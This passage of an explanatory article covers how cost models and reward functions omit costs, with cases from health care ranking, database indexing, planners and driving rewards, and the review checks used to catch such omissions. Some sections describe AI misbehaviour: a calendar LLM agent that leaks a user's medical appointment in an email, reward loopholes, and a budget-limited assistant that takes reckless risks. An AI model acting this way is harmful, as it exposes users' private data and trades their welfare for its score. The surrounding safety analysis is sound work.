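At η = 1, the agent has undone everything that made the existing world better for people than an arbitrary one. In a small grid world example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

Unlike the reversal condition, this scale separates a wrong choice from a harmful one. If the van's delivery is worth $30, the town route leaves a net benefit of $15, compared with $17 for the ring road. The planner has chosen wrongly, but the outcome is still better than if the van had stayed at the depot. By contrast, a robot that knocks over a vase and achieves nothing else falls slightly below the baseline.

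One weakness of the definition is that the shortest description depends on the programming language. Marklund and colleagues concede that someone could construct a language in which the best possible world is also the simplest to describe. Their argument that the orthogonal value is very bad in ordinary languages is also informal, and is based on the building game Minecraft. By their count, 12 symbols of Python can describe a world of random blocks, but almost certainly not a city that anyone would want to live in.

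## How costs come to be missing

Some omissions are oversights, like those Knox and colleagues found in published reward functions for driving. Careful designers miss others because every figure in the cost model is accurate for what it measures. These costs are missing because of what the designer chose to measure, how far ahead the planner calculates, which outcomes it considers, or which events people recorded.

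### Labels that stand in for the goal

A program that learns a cost model from data needs examples labeled with the numbers it should predict. When nobody has recorded the quantity that matters, developers use a recorded proxy instead. The program then learns to predict the proxy, and any difference between the proxy and the quantity that matters carries over into the ranking of actions.

The best-documented case is in health care. Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so software ranks patients by predicted need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used ranking algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above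 the 97th percentile for enrollment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm's label was each patient's total medical spending in the following year. This was reasonable in some ways, since insurers record spending, sicker patients usually cost more, and the program is partly meant to save money. But care that a patient needs and doesn't receive produces no bill. Suppose patient A needs $9,000 of care and receives $8,000, while patient B needs $10,000 and receives $7,500. An algorithm that predicts both bills perfectly still ranks A first, although B needs more care, because the bills leave out $1,000 of A's need and $2,500 of B's.

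Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated on average $1,801 less spending a year than White patients, although everyone in the study had insurance. Possible reasons include transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of their patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but it still learned the lower spending. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and blood tests showed the same pattern, so the finding doesn't depend on counting diagnoses.

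To see how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation without retraining the algorithm. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The standard accuracy check could not have exposed the fault. At the median score, spending in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so the algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Human review did little to account for the missing need. Of the patients doctors enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital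 had chosen at random among patients with the same scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors, changing only the label, and compared the patients each placed in the top 3%.

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
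|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total spending to chronic conditions reduced the group's share of all spending by 4.4 percentage points and nearly doubled the share of Black patients in it. The program exists to save money, but even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have a reason to predict avoidable spending instead of total spending. These programs work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

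The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted spending, but kept the sample, the inputs and the training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

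### Estimates that cover part of the work

A cost model can be right about one part of a workload and omit the rest, as studies of database indexes show. An index is a sorted copy of some of a table's columns, which lets the database find matching rows without reading the whole table. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* states that a suitable set of indexes can make queries faster by orders of magnitude. But whenever a program inserts, deletes or changes a row, the database must also update every index that the change affects. This maintenance cost grows with the number of writes.

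Researchers have known how to count this cost for a long time. *CoPhy* (2011), a paper on software that recommends indexes, gives the cost of an update statement q under a set of indexes X as

cost(q, X) = cost(q_r, X) + Σ ucost(a, q) + c_q.

The first term is the cost of finding the rows to change, the sum adds up the upkeep of each affected index a in X, and c_q is the cost of changing the rows. An index can lower the first term while adding to the sum, so writes can count for it as well as against it. *Predictive Indexing* (2019) similarly subtracts an index's upkeep from the time the index saves on queries.

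These formulas work only if the workload that the software evaluates includes the writes. Suppose an index saves 5 milliseconds on each of 1,000 reads a day and adds 0.4 milliseconds to each of 20,000 writes. It saves 5 seconds a day and adds 8, so the database does 3 more seconds of work. If the test workload contains only reads, the index appears to save 5 seconds. If it also includes half the writes, the index still appears to save 1 second. The software correctly rejects the index only when the test includes more than 62.5% of the writes.

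*Automatic Indexing in Oracle* (Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, 2025) describes the practical reasons why tests of new database indexes can leave out writes. Engineers traditionally run these tests on a copy of the database to avoid disturbing the live one. Capturing everything that happens on the live system and replaying it on the copy is difficult, so they typically select a core set of queries. If that set leaves out writes, the new indexes can slow the workload as a whole even though some queries benefit.

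Oracle's software tests candidate indexes on the live database and includes their upkeep in the test. It hides the indexes from users' queries until it has verified them. It also avoids tables with heavy writes, skipping a table if at least as many rows change in a week as the table holds, or if most of the writes are bulk loads, which insert many rows at once. An index that delays a nightly bulk load can hold up an application that has to wait for the load to finish, so upkeep can also have effects downstream. Chakkappen and colleagues report a 15% improvement in performance on a customer's workload, but that figure is for automatic indexing as a whole, not for counting upkeep alone.

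The database services company Virtual-DBA describes an Azure database where the upkeep of an automatically created index slowed a frequent bulk insert. Resource use rose by 108.15% for the affected statements and by 3.89% for the whole workload. If nothing else changed, those statements had accounted for only about 3.6% of the load beforehand, so a test built from the queries that use the most resources could easily have left them out. Azure's tuning service detected the slowdown, but its reports didn't identify the statement responsible. The engineers found it by searching the query history for that table and period. This is one vendor's account of one database, so it can't show how common the problem is.

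An evaluation can repeat the omission if it scores the indexes with the same cost model that selected them. *Semi-Automatic Index Tuning* (2010), like earlier studies, scored its results with the database's own cost model. This was a legitimate way to separate the quality of the tuning method from errors in the model, and the workload included updates. But such a score cannot reveal a cost that the model lacks. Finding one requires running the whole workload and measuring it. Tests of coding agents can have a similar gap when they check that new code works today but ignore the later effort of maintaining it.

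### Costs that arrive after the planner stops counting

Suppose skipping a machine's service saves $100 now and adds a $300 repair in month 12. Over the year, skipping costs $200 more than servicing. A planner that counts only the next six months includes the saving but not the repair, so it skips the service.

Replanning every month doesn't fix this. By the time the repair is within six months of the current date, it is too late for the service, and every remaining option includes the same $300, so it can't affect the choice. If the decision recurs every year, the planner skips the service each time, and ten skipped services save $1,000 but lead to $3,000 of repairs. Battery wear can follow the same pattern, with a small gain on each use and a large bill years later.

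A horizon of at least twelve months reverses the choice, unless the planner also discounts heavily. With a monthly discount factor γ, the repair adds $300γ¹² to the cost of skipping, an amount that falls below $100 when γ is less than about 0.913. At γ = 0.99 the repair counts as $266 and the planner books the service, but at γ = 0.9 it counts as $85 and the planner skips the service, however long the horizon. The designer also needs to know how often a skipped service leads to a repair, because if it does so less than one time in three, the expected repair cost is under $100 and skipping is the right choice.

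A cost can also disappear because the process itself ends. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that work with a budget. Gains add to the budget, losses reduce it, and the process stops when it reaches zero. The agent can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of b, an outcome with reward R counts in its calculations as

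max(−b, R).

One example is an agent that invests money for a company. Bankruptcy ends the agent's losses, but the person who deployed it may still be liable for the debts.

Their example of the effect is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. The user ends the conversation if the budget runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme answer that goes into great depth. These are the values with one round left and a budget of 10:

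| Action | Possible rewards | True expected value | Value the agent calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 always | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent chooses the extreme answer because its calculation puts that answer ahead by 1. The calculation leaves out an expected loss of 1 for the moderate answer and 4.5 for the extreme one. Including these losses makes the extreme answer worth 2.5 less to the user than the moderate one. With these numbers and one round left, the extreme answer stays ahead in the agent's calculation until the budget exceeds 50.

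A heavier penalty for the worst outcome has no effect here, because a penalty of 1,000 also counts as 10 when the budget is 10. A higher reward for a safe alternative does work. In the example, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9 instead of 1. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that rewards can steer the agent away from a particular outcome if two of the available actions have no possible outcomes in common. Without such a pair, this isn't guaranteed.

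Lengthening the horizon also helps, because an agent that runs out of budget early loses all later rewards. In one comparison, the agent stopped taking a risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. But a long horizon combined with a small budget can make the agent too cautious, preferring actions that keep the process going over actions with higher expected rewards. These are theoretical results for a perfectly rational agent with one resource and known probabilities, and they don't establish how often deployed agents behave this way.

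### Outcomes dropped for speed

The computation needed to plan with uncertain outcomes grows quickly with the size of the problem. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion possible states, and each action may lead to several of them. A reduced model speeds up the search by keeping only some of each action's outcomes. The simplest version keeps the most likely outcome and treats it as certain. If something else happens, the planner makes a new plan from the resulting state. This approach became popular after a planner called FF-Replan used it to win a planning competition in 2004.

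A reduced model can leave out a side effect even when every cost in it is correct, because it gives a costly outcome a probability of zero. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot on a sidewalk that slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. Suppose the trip takes 5 minutes at high speed and 7 at low speed, and the robot's owner considers a slide as bad as a 50-minute delay. The expected costs are 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10 at high speed and 7 + 0.02 × 50 = 8 at low speed, so the robot should go slowly. A planner using a reduced model without the slide compares 5 with 7 and selects high speed.

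The paper concentrates on a narrower harm, having to stop and replan in an unsafe place such as the street or the middle of an intersection. A planner with the full model never has to do this, because its policy already covers every state it can reach. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore use a mixed model, which includes all outcomes for some actions and only the most likely outcome for the rest. The extra detail belongs in the states that lead to danger, because modeling only the street accurately would not keep the robot from sliding into it.

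A person first specifies which features make a state unsafe for replanning. The program then uses thirty samples from short random walks to estimate how likely each state is to lead to an unsafe one. Where the estimate is 0.25 or more, the planner considers all outcomes. The experiments compared this mixed model with models that kept one or two outcomes for every action. They used a racetrack problem, a sailing problem and an electric-car charging problem based on data from a university campus. The table shows how many times the planner reached an unsafe state with no action ready, averaged over 100 trials and given as a range across versions of each problem.

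| Problem | One outcome | Two outcomes | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging | 11.9 to 19.9 | 6.6 to 12.1 | 0 |
| Racetrack | 20.8 to 28.0 | 0 to 16.3 | 0 to 17.0 |
| Sailing | 9.6 to 52.9 | 11.6 to 33.2 | 0 to 13.3 |

The one-outcome plans also cost 9% to 88% more than the optimal plan, while the mixed model's plans cost 0.3% to 17% more. The mixed model kept most of the gain in speed, taking 21% to 46% less time than solving the full problem on car charging and at least 72% less on the other two problems.

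On one racetrack, the mixed model averaged 17.0 unsafe replans, compared with 11.6 for the two-outcome model. In two of the six sailing problems, keeping two outcomes produced more unsafe replans than keeping one, which suggests that extra detail helps only if it covers the dangerous outcomes. The method can also leave out a danger, because a state with an estimated 0.2 probability of leading to harm falls below the threshold. Nor does the program look for features that nobody has marked as unsafe. These were small test problems from 2019, so the percentages are weak evidence about current planners, but any planner that drops outcomes to save time can make the same mistake.

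### Harm that never enters the data

A learned cost model has no basis for estimating a cost that never appears in its training data. A cost can be missing because people avoided the action that causes it. Suppose drivers stay away from a low underpass after heavy rain. A million of their trips will include no flooded engines, and a program trained on those trips will estimate the cost of the underpass from dry days. Since the underpass is a shortcut, the program will rank it first even after heavy rain. More trips by the same drivers would not correct the error, because they would still avoid the underpass in those conditions.

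In other cases the harm happens often, but somebody else records it. Suppose a delivery firm's recorded costs average $10 a trip with a standard deviation of $4, and each trip also does an average of $3 of damage that appears only in other people's accounts. The true cost is $13 a trip, but the firm's average will stay close to $10 however many trips it records. The standard error of that average over n trips is 4/√n, so it falls from $0.40 for 100 trips to $0.04 for 10,000. The firm becomes more confident in the wrong figure, which at 10,000 trips is about 75 standard errors below the true cost.

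The health care algorithm shows the same limit at a larger scale. The bias was still present in the manufacturer's check of 3,695,943 patients, about 74 times as many as in the hospital study. Changing the label greatly reduced the bias with the same sample and inputs. The larger check was not a clean test of the effect of more training data, since nobody trained the algorithm on samples of different sizes. The label came from bills, but the evidence of unmet need was in diagnoses and test results. Finding a missing cost usually takes a different kind of record, such as the other party's accounts or a supervised trial of the action that people avoid.

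Users may also know less about a planner's model when it is learned from data. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that people who write a model and a goal together tend to keep the two consistent. Writing the model forces them to think about the relevant part of the world, and the goal then covers the facts they want changed or left alone. Someone who sets a goal for a learned model may not know which facts it includes or what they refer to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". The model may also wrongly treat a side effect as impossible, so the user sees no reason to forbid it. Untrained users may expect the planner to follow ordinary social norms, such as not injuring people, without being told.

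A general-purpose model may represent side effects that aren't part of the goal, which could help the planner notice what its users have missed. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise illustrate this with a truck that leaks oil as it drives to a factory. The oil blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal is only to reach the factory, but the model also tracks the oil, so the planner can find a plan that cleans up a few patches on the way.

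Klassen, McIlraith and Muise acknowledge that people built that model by hand and included the oil deliberately. Nothing in the records of trucks that never leaked would lead a learned model to include it, so the benefit depends on data that show the side effect. They therefore recommend that researchers learn more of an action's effects than a particular objective requires. Their paper is an argument without experiments, and it leaves open whether learned models will hide more side effects than they reveal.

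### Signs of each cause

The causes call for different repairs, and each tends to leave its own kind of evidence.

| Cause | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|
| The label is a proxy | Predictions match the label, but people or actions with the same score differ on a direct measure of the goal |
| The estimate covers part of the work | The tasks in the test get faster or cheaper while the total bill rises |
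| The horizon is short | The preferred action changes when the planner counts costs further ahead, or past the end of the process |
| The model leaves out outcomes for speed | The system keeps reaching states for which it has no planned action |
| The data never show the cost | The planner prefers an action with few or no records, or complaints and bills turn up in somebody else's files |

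## Checking a cost model before it is used

Designers can find many missing costs before a robot moves or a training run starts. They need the cost model, a description of the actions and a few reviewers who know the setting. The reviewers first list what each action changes and for whom. Next, they look for harmful situations the list missed. Finally, they test whether the model ranks outcomes sensibly.

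### Listing what each action changes

A small robot delivers parcels in an apartment complex, and its cost model counts minutes and electricity. The robot can drive along a path, ride an elevator, leave a parcel at a door and fast-charge its battery. To check the model, reviewers make a table with a column for each action and a row for each thing an action can change. They note who bears each change and mark it "counted" if the cost model includes it, "excluded" if someone considered it and decided to leave it out, or "forgotten" if it is missing and nobody decided to leave it out.

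| What changes, and for whom | Drive along path | Ride elevator | Leave parcel | Fast-charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent (operator) | Priced | Priced | Priced | Priced |
| Electricity (operator, building owner) | Priced | Free | – | Priced |
| Battery wear (operator's workshop) | Forgotten | – | – | Forgotten |
| Room to pass (pedestrians, wheelchair users) | Forgotten | – | Forgotten | – |
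| Wait for the elevator (residents) | – | Forgotten | – | – |
| Condition of the parcel (recipient) | Free | – | Forgotten | – |
| Noise (residents) | Free | – | – | Free |

Of the 16 effects in the table, 6 are priced, 4 are free (including the noise of both driving and charging) and 6 are forgotten. Free and forgotten effects both add zero to the estimate, so the planner treats them alike. But a free cell has a name and a reason, such as the building owner's agreement to pay for the elevator's power. If nobody can give a reason, the cell belongs under "forgotten".

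Reviewers can fill in the rows in two passes. In the first, they ask what each action uses up, wears out, moves, blocks or leaves behind. In the second, they ask whom it might affect. That list can be long. Knox and colleagues give one for a driverless car: passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians, cyclists and residents, and society at large. How much weight each group's interests deserve can also vary by region, and even for the same car in different circumstances. In the apartment complex, considering wheelchair users reveals that a parcel left in a corridor takes up the same space as the robot does, and for longer.

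The cells that already have a cost need checking too, because a cost can be attached to the wrong measurement. Knox and colleagues consider measuring a car's progress as the share of its route it has covered. On this measure, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, though they would rather commute in the second car. A delivery robot scored this way would get half credit for abandoning a parcel halfway to its destination.

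An omitted cost can stay at zero if, by the reversal condition, it differs too little between the options to change the choice. If slow charging looks $0.20 cheaper than fast charging, and battery wear costs differ by at most $0.05 either way, the reviewers can leave wear at zero for that choice and record the bound. Likewise, the residents' wait can't affect how the robot gets upstairs if the elevator is the only way up, though it may affect what time of day the robot should go.

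### Finding hazards that the list missed

A table of separate actions tends to miss harm that depends on timing or on how two machines interact. Safety engineers look for such harm with methods like System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is widely used in aviation and autonomous vehicles. STPA covers failures of control in a whole system as well as broken parts.

The analysts first name the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that can lead to those losses. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For every command in the diagram, they ask how giving it, or not giving it, could create a hazard. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command and write a constraint to rule it out.

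For the delivery robot, one loss is that a resident can't leave the building, and one hazard is that the elevator is out of service. The table applies STPA's four types of unsafe command to "move through the elevator door".

| Type | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The robot stays in the doorway during a fire alarm | Clear the doorway whenever an alarm sounds |
| Given when unsafe | The robot enters beside a wheelchair user, who can no longer turn to get out | Enter only if enough floor stays free |
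| Given too early, too late or out of order | The robot enters while passengers are getting out | Wait until they have left |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The robot halts on the threshold and the door can't close | Start only if the robot can finish crossing |

Suppose the robot stops whenever it loses its wireless signal, and the elevator's steel walls block that signal. The robot could then halt on the threshold, and if the elevator door reopens whenever it touches something, it would never close. Each precaution is sensible on its own, but together they can put the elevator out of service. The inventory included the residents' wait during an ordinary ride of a minute or so, but not their wait if the elevator is stuck all afternoon.

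*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of conflict between individually safe features as a reason to apply STPA to language-model agents. Its example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, change events and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that discloses the medical appointment. A check of the scheduling task alone would pass, because the agent resolved the scheduling conflict.

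Doshi and colleagues begin by listing what each stakeholder values, including both the user and the other people at the meeting, who are affected indirectly. They then turn each value into a loss. A leak is a loss because the user values privacy, and so is a late notice, because the other attendees value timely news. Next, they ask which behavior could cause each loss, decide which losses are important enough to address, and write requirements. In the example, notices must leave out private information unless the user authorizes it, and every attendee must hear about a change promptly. Finally, they turn these requirements into rules on tool calls that a separate program can enforce, so that safety doesn't depend on the language model following instructions.

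To test the idea, the paper models the agent and its tools in Alloy, a modeling language whose analyzer searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the search quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This result covers only the hazards and tools in the model. The paper is a worked example and doesn't measure whether STPA finds more than an informal discussion would.

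The rules can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that would block the agent from sending any email after it has listed the user's events. This protects privacy, but the agent presumably has to list events to find a scheduling conflict, so it could never send the notices that another rule requires.

Some teams now use language models to help with hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and identifies hazards in the analysis process. For example, someone could tamper with the system description to steer the results, or a report could be released with unresolved validation errors. A person should therefore check both the inputs and outputs of an automated analysis.

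### Eight checks on the numbers

An inventory and a hazard analysis identify which outcomes matter, but they don't test whether the numbers assigned to those outcomes make sense. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for this purpose and tried them on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 publications, including every one they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when the survey began and some from respected autonomous-driving venues. They arbitrarily chose 10 for close study and asked the researchers for details missing from the papers.

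| Check | What the reviewer looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 had such rewards; 2 more arguably did |
| Preference ordering | Two drives that the reward ranks differently from people | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | A collision risk that people would not accept | All 9 set a weaker standard than a drunk teenager's driving |
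| Learnable loopholes | Bad behavior in a trained system that raises its reward | No blatant cases; one milder case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but leaves the score unchanged | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward adjusted until the trained system behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
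| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discounting, time steps or end of a drive | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, and one that fails any of the last four needs a closer look. Most of the checks need only the formula and some arithmetic, but checking for loopholes requires a record of how a trained system behaved, and checking for trial-and-error design requires knowing how the designers worked.

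The eighth check matters because the time step and discount factor can change how much a penalty counts, so a reader can't work that out from the penalty alone. In the one paper that reported all the details thoroughly, the collision penalty was as high as 100, the time step was a tenth of a second and the discount factor was 0.9. A collision five seconds away is 50 steps ahead, so a penalty of 100 counts as 100 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5.

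Tuning a reward by trial and error is risky because a reward tuned with one learning algorithm, in one simulator and over short training runs may work badly elsewhere. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers are tuning hints that they keep separate from the true reward, or when designers change the true reward because watching the system has taught them something new about what matters.

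### Rewards for hints about how to drive

A reward at the end of a long drive gives a learning program little information about which of its many actions helped. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In the 13 publications that used it, the rewards and penalties covered such things as staying near the center of the lane, overtaking, changing lanes and steering straight. Each of these hints about how to drive well can be wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes makes a car less likely to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

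Even a genuine cost, such as fuel, can discourage a maneuver that avoids a crash. Knox and colleagues answer that a correctly weighted fuel cost would rarely matter next to the cost of a collision, and that trading one genuine cost against another can improve the total. The total can get worse, however, when a planner accepts a genuine cost for a better score on a hint.

Eight of the 13 publications were among the 10 that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two reported that its racing car stayed near the center of the track, as the reward encouraged, and so didn't take the best line.

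Some forms of shaping are safe. The best-known form gives every state s a potential Φ(s) and changes the reward r for a step from s to s′ into

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so the hints shift the total by the same amount whatever the agent does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that this kind of shaping is sure to preserve the ranking of two ways of behaving only if both start from the same distribution of states. A penalty for distance from the lane's center has no such guarantee, because its effect doesn't cancel.

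### Comparing preference orderings

To check a preference ordering, a reviewer picks two outcomes that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates the score of each. If people consider drive A worse than drive B, A should score lower. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten papers they studied closely, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth.

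The reward published with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, shows what can go wrong. It gives 1 point for each meter of progress and 0.05 for each kilometer per hour of added speed. It deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, and up to 2 for being in the wrong lane. On a 1-kilometer route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes at the halfway mark, in the wrong lane, scores

500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501,

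while the parked car scores 0. By this reckoning, wrecking the car costs as much as driving a fiftieth of a millimeter earns.

Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher, though one of the seven was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The check shows that a fault exists but doesn't measure its size, so the most informative pairs are those where people have a strong preference.

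### Calculating an indifference point

The other two reward functions scored the parked car above the crash, as they should. That leaves open how much risk of a crash they allow when the car might also arrive safely. To find out, Knox and colleagues calculate the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

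In a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections, the car loses 0.01 points in each 0.2-second time step, loses 10 points for a collision and gains 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds and covers about 20 meters, and that a parked car waits until the 20-second limit.

| Outcome | Time steps | Time penalty | Other reward | Total |
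|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful crossing | 20 | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crash halfway across | 10 | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Staying parked | 100 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Substituting the totals gives

−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p),

so p = 9.1/10.9 ≈ 0.835. At that point the car completes 0.835/0.165 ≈ 5.06 crossings for each crash. The crash itself adds half a crossing, which makes 5.56 crossings of 0.02 kilometers, or about 0.11 kilometers per collision. The reward therefore ranks driving above staying parked even for a car that crashes every 120 meters.

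The strictest of the nine reward functions had an indifference point of about 1 kilometer per collision. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. That gives roughly one collision in 2,000 kilometers, so a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable under the strictest reward function.

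An indifference point shows when driving earns more reward than not driving, which matters if the car can decline a trip or wait for a safer moment. It doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because under the intersection reward a car that never crashes still scores higher than one that sometimes does.

The result also depends on how staying parked is scored. If it carried no penalty, because the car never entered the simulation, the figure would be 0.26 kilometers per collision instead of 0.11. The human figures count only collisions reported to the police, while the reward penalizes any collision. But these differences are small compared with the gap. With everything else unchanged, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to require 2,000 kilometers per collision.

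A low collision penalty can be useful in training because a learning program that starts out driving badly may respond to a huge penalty by never moving, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a driving policy that is already reasonably good, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. In the second case, the small penalty is temporary, and the final reward still has to pass the check.

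### Missing and redundant attributes

A reviewer can easily use the inventory to check for missing attributes. For each row, the reviewer imagines two runs that differ only in that respect and calculates both scores. If the scores are equal and nobody marked the effect as having zero cost, the model is missing a cost for it. In the intersection example, a car that crosses in 4 seconds scores 0.8 whether it lurches or glides, so the reward doesn't account for passengers' comfort. Of the eight driving attributes that Knox and colleagues list, this reward covers progress, time and collisions, but omits the law, fuel, wear, passengers' experience and most effects on people outside the car.

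Official performance measures can fail the same check. California requires companies to report how far their self-driving cars travel between disengagements, which occur when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. This measure covers distance and a count of one undesirable event, which are two of the eight attributes. It can also conflict with a count of collisions, because frequent takeovers by a cautious safety driver prevent crashes but shorten the reported distance.

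A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found similar gaps. It lists nine publications on driving that left comfort out of the reward, and reports that the rewards it examined consistently overlooked economic costs such as fuel. Its sample shares several papers with the earlier review, including CARLA and the intersection paper, so it is only partly independent evidence.

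Adding a term for every missing side effect can make a cost model count the same harm twice. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include crash damage to the car. The designer can't just delete one of them, because only the collision penalty covers injuries to people and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear.

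Suppose a collision by the delivery robot costs $600, made up of $400 in harm to others and $200 in repairs to the robot. The cost model assigns $600 to a collision and then adds the $200 for repairs again, for a total of $800. A short path costs $3 in time and has a 1% chance of a collision, while a long path costs $10 in time and has no collision risk.

| | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
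| True cost | $3 + 0.01 × $600 = $9 | $10 |
| Estimate with repairs counted twice | $3 + 0.01 × $800 = $11 | $10 |

The planner picks the long path, although the short one costs less. The remedy is to split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the robot, and to count the repairs only once. Knox and colleagues warn that such overlaps can be hard to separate. The split also leaves open how to set each penalty.

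### Automating the checks

Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions in driving apart from these manual checks, some of which they consider impractical to do by hand. Driving is too complex, for example, for anyone to work through every way a reward might encourage bad behavior. Several projects have since automated part of the checking.

One approach is model checking, in which a program explores the possible states of a formal model and tests whether a stated property always holds. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes using it on driving rewards before training, for example to check that the penalty for unsafe behavior always exceeds the sum of the other rewards. The CARLA reward would fail this check. The intersection reward would pass, because its collision penalty is 10 and its other rewards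 never add up to more than 1. Its indifference point is still 110 meters per collision, so proving this property does not show that the penalty is large enough.

Muslimani and colleagues turn the comparison of preference orderings into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of outcomes, and a program counts the pairs that the reward function orders in the same way (P) and in the opposite way (Q). If there are no ties, the score is

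(P − Q)/(P + Q),

which runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In their example, a safe drive earns 10 points, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash, has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked, while most people would reverse the two. The other five of the six pairs agree, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

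Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning to choose between pairs of reward functions for a simple grid world. In 65% of choices made from the formulas alone, participants picked the function that trained the better agent. This rose to 93% when they also saw a score for how closely each function's ranking of outcomes matched a reference ranking. The reference ranking came from the task's own performance measure, not from a human expert, and the comparison left out the time an expert would need to produce one. In this small world, 12 varied outcomes gave nearly the same scores as 1,200.

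Harder tasks may need much more data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a racing game, found that the score predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The full dataset had 400 preferences, but the main experiments collected 10 per round for at most four rounds, so the score probably helped little there. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) nevertheless extends the score to rewards that a program learns from data.

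The score also gives every pair equal weight. Twelve outcomes form 66 pairs, so a reward function that gets only one pair wrong scores 64/66, or 0.97, even if its one error is to rank a fatal crash above a parked car. Reviewers should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

### Testing a reward with small edits

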